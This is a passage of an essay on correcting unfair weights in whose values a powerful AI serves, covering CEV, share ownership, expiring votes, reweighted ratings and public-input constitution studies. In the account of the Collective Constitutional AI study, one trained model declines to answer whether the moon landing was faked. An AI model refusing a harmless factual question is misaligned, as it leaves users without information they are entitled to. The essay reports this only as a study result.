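Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the third kind of preference to become more common as people get richer, because they will already have satisfied their more limited wants. They also warn that bargains depend on how much power each side starts with and what happens if talks fail. A company could extract concessions by threatening to do something the public hates.

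Some deals could still help. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes goods that many people value somewhat, such as less poverty in distant countries, but that each would neglect in favour of private spending. Everyone can gain by agreeing to pay for them jointly. Goldstein and Salib add that even parties who want unlimited resources can gain from specialising and sharing inventions. But if cooperation doubles the company's 80 units and the public's 20, they end up with 160 and 40, and the ratio is still 4 to 1.

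## Procedures that keep early weights open to correction

A funder's excess weight is easier to correct if it expires on a set date or if people other than the funder can remove it. Companies and legislatures have used both methods with some success. AI developers have mostly asked the public how their models should behave and then decided for themselves what to change. Any procedure for correcting unfair weights can also make fair ones easier to overturn.

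### Counting everyone or counting shares

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should start by counting everyone alive, regardless of who builds it. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It would then act where those wishes largely agreed, requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky wrote that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". The same argument applies to a company that pays the programmers.

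Yudkowsky supports this with a thought experiment about terrorists who are about to build such an AI and are cautious enough to want advice. Neither they nor their enemies would accept advice to favour the other side's values, so advice that both could follow can't single out any person or group. Counting everyone also gives rival groups less reason to fight over who builds the AI, and allows for the possibility that the builders' own moral views are badly wrong.

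Equal counting doesn't guarantee equal influence. In Yudkowsky's first version, a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might block a weak, confused wish of 60%, though he later doubts in the essay that this rule should be there from the start. Whoever designs the method for estimating what people "would want" also gains influence. If the company's engineers decide that a better-informed public would want the company to earn more, the company has the effective weight even though the stated weight belongs to the public. Nobody knows how to build an AI of this kind, so there is no evidence of how it would behave.

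Bostrom's Open Global Investment proposal leaves control with shareholders, subject to government regulation. Anyone in the world could buy shares, and governments, pension funds and charities could buy them for people who can't afford to. Bostrom argues that property law is better tested than any new international body, and that investors in many countries would have a reason to protect the company instead of seizing or sabotaging it. Funders might accept the plan because, as Bostrom describes it, it is "basically the status quo". Bostrom holds this view without great conviction and intends the model mainly for the period before AI far surpasses people.

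The argument that share ownership is fairer depends on the alternative it is compared with. If the United States nationalised the work, 95.8% of the world's people would have no say. Bostrom measures this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. The nationalised project scores 0.96, even if all Americans have equal influence. World share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, and one vote per person would score 0. Bostrom would also allow classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If the founders owned 1% of the shares, all in the top class, and everyone else's were in the bottom class, the founders would have 91% of the votes (1,000 of every 1,099).

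Shares can change hands, so one funder's weight may fade, but weight would still depend on money, as it did in Prussia. Bostrom also wants to use treaties, pledges against punitive taxes and data centres in several countries to make it as hard as possible for governments to take over the company. These measures would protect investors from an abusive government, but they could also obstruct a public that wanted to reduce the shareholders' control. Governments could still regulate what the AI does.

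The two proposals are compatible in principle, because shareholders could own a company whose AI gives everyone equal weight. The public's weight would then depend on whether the shareholders could change the AI's goals.

### Votes that expire

When the discount-voucher company Groupon went public in 2011, its founders held shares with 150 votes each. Under the company's charter, those shares automatically became ordinary shares with one vote each five years later. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, recommends that companies with unequal voting rights equalize them within seven years of going public.

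An expiry date is useful where the favoured party can block reform. On the council where the funder has 4 of the 8 votes and a motion needs 5, the funder can block any cut to its weight. But if its votes are due to fall from 4 to 1 after ten years, the cut happens without a motion, and the funder has to find a fifth vote to prevent it.

The funder might get that vote from an ally or buy it, so an extension should need the consent of most of the other parties. The funder could also use the ten years to gain other kinds of influence, such as ownership of the computers. Some expiry rules have no date, such as the one for the special share held by Anthropic's founders, which lapses if too few of them remain in the group. That could take decades.

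If the AI uses an explicit formula, developers can write a weight's expiry into it. If the funder's weight dropped from 4 to 1 at the end of year ten, the funder would have a reason to rush through the decisions it cares about in year nine. Lowering the weight by 0.3 a year would bring it to 1 at the same time and give the funder less reason to rush.

### Recounts on a schedule

The United States divides the 435 seats in its House of Representatives among the states by population after each ten-year census. Congress used to pass a new law each time. The 1920 census found for the first time that most Americans lived in urban areas, and members who stood to lose from redividing the seats blocked the new law. The shares based on the 1910 census stayed in force until the election of 1932.

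A 1929 law made the reapportionment of House seats automatic unless Congress adopts a different plan, and seats have moved after every census since. After the 2020 census, seven seats moved. Texas gained two, and California lost a seat for the first time. In the 1920s, states that stood to lose seats could block the change by keeping Congress from passing a law. Such states still have the same reasons to object, but they now need Congress to pass a new law to stop the change.

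Since 1941, a fixed formula has also left little to bargain over. Every state gets one seat, and each further seat goes to the state with the highest value of

population / √(n × (n + 1))

where n is the number of seats it already has. A state with 4 million people and 2 seats scores about 1.63 million, and a state with 6 million people and 4 seats scores about 1.34 million, so the smaller state gets the next seat.

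If the counting rule is biased, each recount repeats the bias. Before the Civil War, the formula for House seats counted three-fifths of the enslaved population, who could not vote, so free voters in slave states received extra weight at every census. The recount also adjusted weights only between states, so it did not correct unequal districts within them.

An AI project could count its stakeholders again every few years and update their weights, which would help if ten times as many people came to depend on the system. But counting only current users would reward the company for driving away people the AI served badly. The count would have to include everyone the AI affects, and someone other than the company should probably do it.

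### An amendment body without a funder's veto

A project can also let the funder vote on ordinary business but not on the weights, which addresses the problem of parties voting on their own excess weight. On the 8-vote council, for example, any three of the four other parties could be allowed to change the weights.

The American courts that ordered equal districts are the best evidence that an outside body can correct early weights. Bostrom describes a less clear case, the satellite consortium Intelsat. Member countries had votes in proportion to their investment and their use of the network, but a second chamber gave each country one vote, and some decisions needed more than a simple majority. The United States dominated at first, and other countries gradually gained power. The second chamber may have helped, but greater investment and use by other countries would have raised their share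 of the votes anyway.

An amendment body can fail if the company pays its staff, supplies all its evidence or refuses to carry out its decisions. To protect foreign investors, Bostrom suggests that data centres run only while enough key holders keep sending them signed messages. The same device might help enforce an amendment body's decisions. If an assembly appointed nine key holders and the computers needed five messages, any five of them could stop the computers by staying silent. This would cut off everyone who relied on the AI, so the company might not believe the threat in a dispute over a small excess.

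### Retraining with reweighted ratings

Changing how votes are divided on a council does not change a model that has already been trained, so developers have to retrain it. They can return to a version from before one group had too much weight and train it again on the old ratings, changing how much each group's ratings count. To do this, they need to have saved that version and recorded which group each rating came from. Group-aware reward methods also require this record.

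Suppose the company's side supplied 8,000 of 10,000 ratings and the public's side 2,000. Counting each of the public's ratings four times makes the groups equal without hiring anyone, but the result is less precise. The usual measure is

effective number of ratings = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

which gives 16,000² / 40,000 = 6,400. The reweighted data are about as informative as 6,400 ratings that all count the same. If the public's side had supplied only 100 ratings, each would have to count 99 times, and the effective number would be 396. A few careless raters could then change the model's behaviour.

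Reweighting can't supply the views of people who never rated anything, or the judgments raters would have made about answers they never saw. Like any restart, it also leaves older biases in place.

### Asking the public what to change

The closest thing to a test of such retraining is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a study by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. The researchers asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates and unsuitable entries.

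Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 95% of a group containing four-fifths of the participants agreed, and 20% of the other group did, the statement would have 80% support overall but score only 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. The cut-off was about 0.72, so a large group could not impose a rule on a small one. But either group could keep out a rule that the other badly wanted.

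Participants agreed with each other on most statements. About half the ideas in their constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

The researchers then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the pretraining text and the random seeds. The public model showed less bias than the other model on all nine social dimensions tested, such as disability, and did about as well at mathematics and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. Raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless the models were. Changing the written rules can therefore change behaviour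 in the intended direction. But both models also learned from the same human ratings of helpfulness, so the people who gave those ratings kept whatever weight they had.

Huang and colleagues made the final decisions about the public constitution. They supplied 21 opening statements, reworded the winning statements, and stopped at 95 distinct ideas because Anthropic's constitution had 95. They also removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model couldn't do so. They disclose these choices and note that the exercise didn't cover how companies are governed. Anthropic later added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

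OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise with about 1,000 English-reading people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 requests that OpenAI had selected. The model GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's written specification, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. If that figure compares pairs of answers, random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the specification.

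Disagreements centred on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. These subjects reveal little about how much weight OpenAI's own commercial interests should have. Researchers and a model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. The company said it was less likely to adopt changes to its higher-ranking rules, and it didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

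According to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update*, OpenAI accepted a change on political content for broad audiences, rejected one on political content tailored to particular audiences, and deferred one on erotica. It had a serious reason for caution about politics, because people who judge one answer at a time may not consider what happens when a chatbot produces targeted persuasion for millions of users. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that, two months after the deferral, OpenAI said it would allow erotica for adults. The timing doesn't show whether the participants' views influenced that decision, since the company may also have had commercial reasons.

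Efforts in 2026 have involved more people without giving them more formal power. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, in which 64% feared job losses from AI and 48% ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes for it. Such a survey can inform a company's decisions but doesn't give the public a vote on them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January, lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks external reviewers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a legal critique, objects that the document places Anthropic above the businesses and people who use Claude, and that its thoroughness can make open questions look settled.

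These exercises help show where a company's rules differ from public opinion. They are weak as corrections because the company chooses the questions and can ignore the answers. A company could strengthen them by promising in advance to adopt any change that passes a stated threshold, or to let an outside body judge its reasons for refusing.

### The cost of easy revision

A public that can easily change the weights can also misuse that power. Yudkowsky accepts that if 80% of humanity were still selfish after the AI had allowed for their wish to be better people, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. A later government or a richer company could likewise change fair weights to exclude people.

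Suppose the project reviews its weights every few years. At each review, unfair weights have a 30% chance of becoming fair, and fair weights have a 10% chance of becoming unfair. In the long run, the weights are unfair 10 / (10 + 30) = 25% of the time, whatever they were at the start. Now suppose a stricter amendment rule halves both chances. The long-run figure is still 25%, but unfair weights last an average of 6.7 reviews instead of 3.3, and fair weights last 20 instead of 10. The stricter rule is therefore better if the weights start out fair and worse if they start out unfair.

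An asymmetric rule can improve on both. If restoring equal weights takes a simple majority and departing from them takes three-quarters, the chance of a good change might stay at 30% while the chance of a bad one falls to 2%. The weights would then be unfair only about 6% of the time. But the rule has to define the fair ratio in advance, and a funder that helped to write it might get 4 to 1 recorded as the baseline. The rule would then protect the funder's extra weight.

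Yudkowsky considered building in permanent rights for minorities but decided against it, because the programmers would probably get some of those rights wrong. He also warns against early rules that are hard to undo. For instance, if every change requires a compromise, dropping that requirement does too. He would instead allow a "Last Judge" to look at the outcome before the AI acts and either approve it or shut the AI down, but not alter the outcome.

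Even this power could give someone too much weight. A judge who can keep rejecting outcomes can wait for a personal favourite, so Yudkowsky suggests allowing about three attempts. The same limit would be sensible for a company that consults the public. If the company can repeat the consultation with new questions until it likes the answers, the public's votes will do little to restrict what it does.
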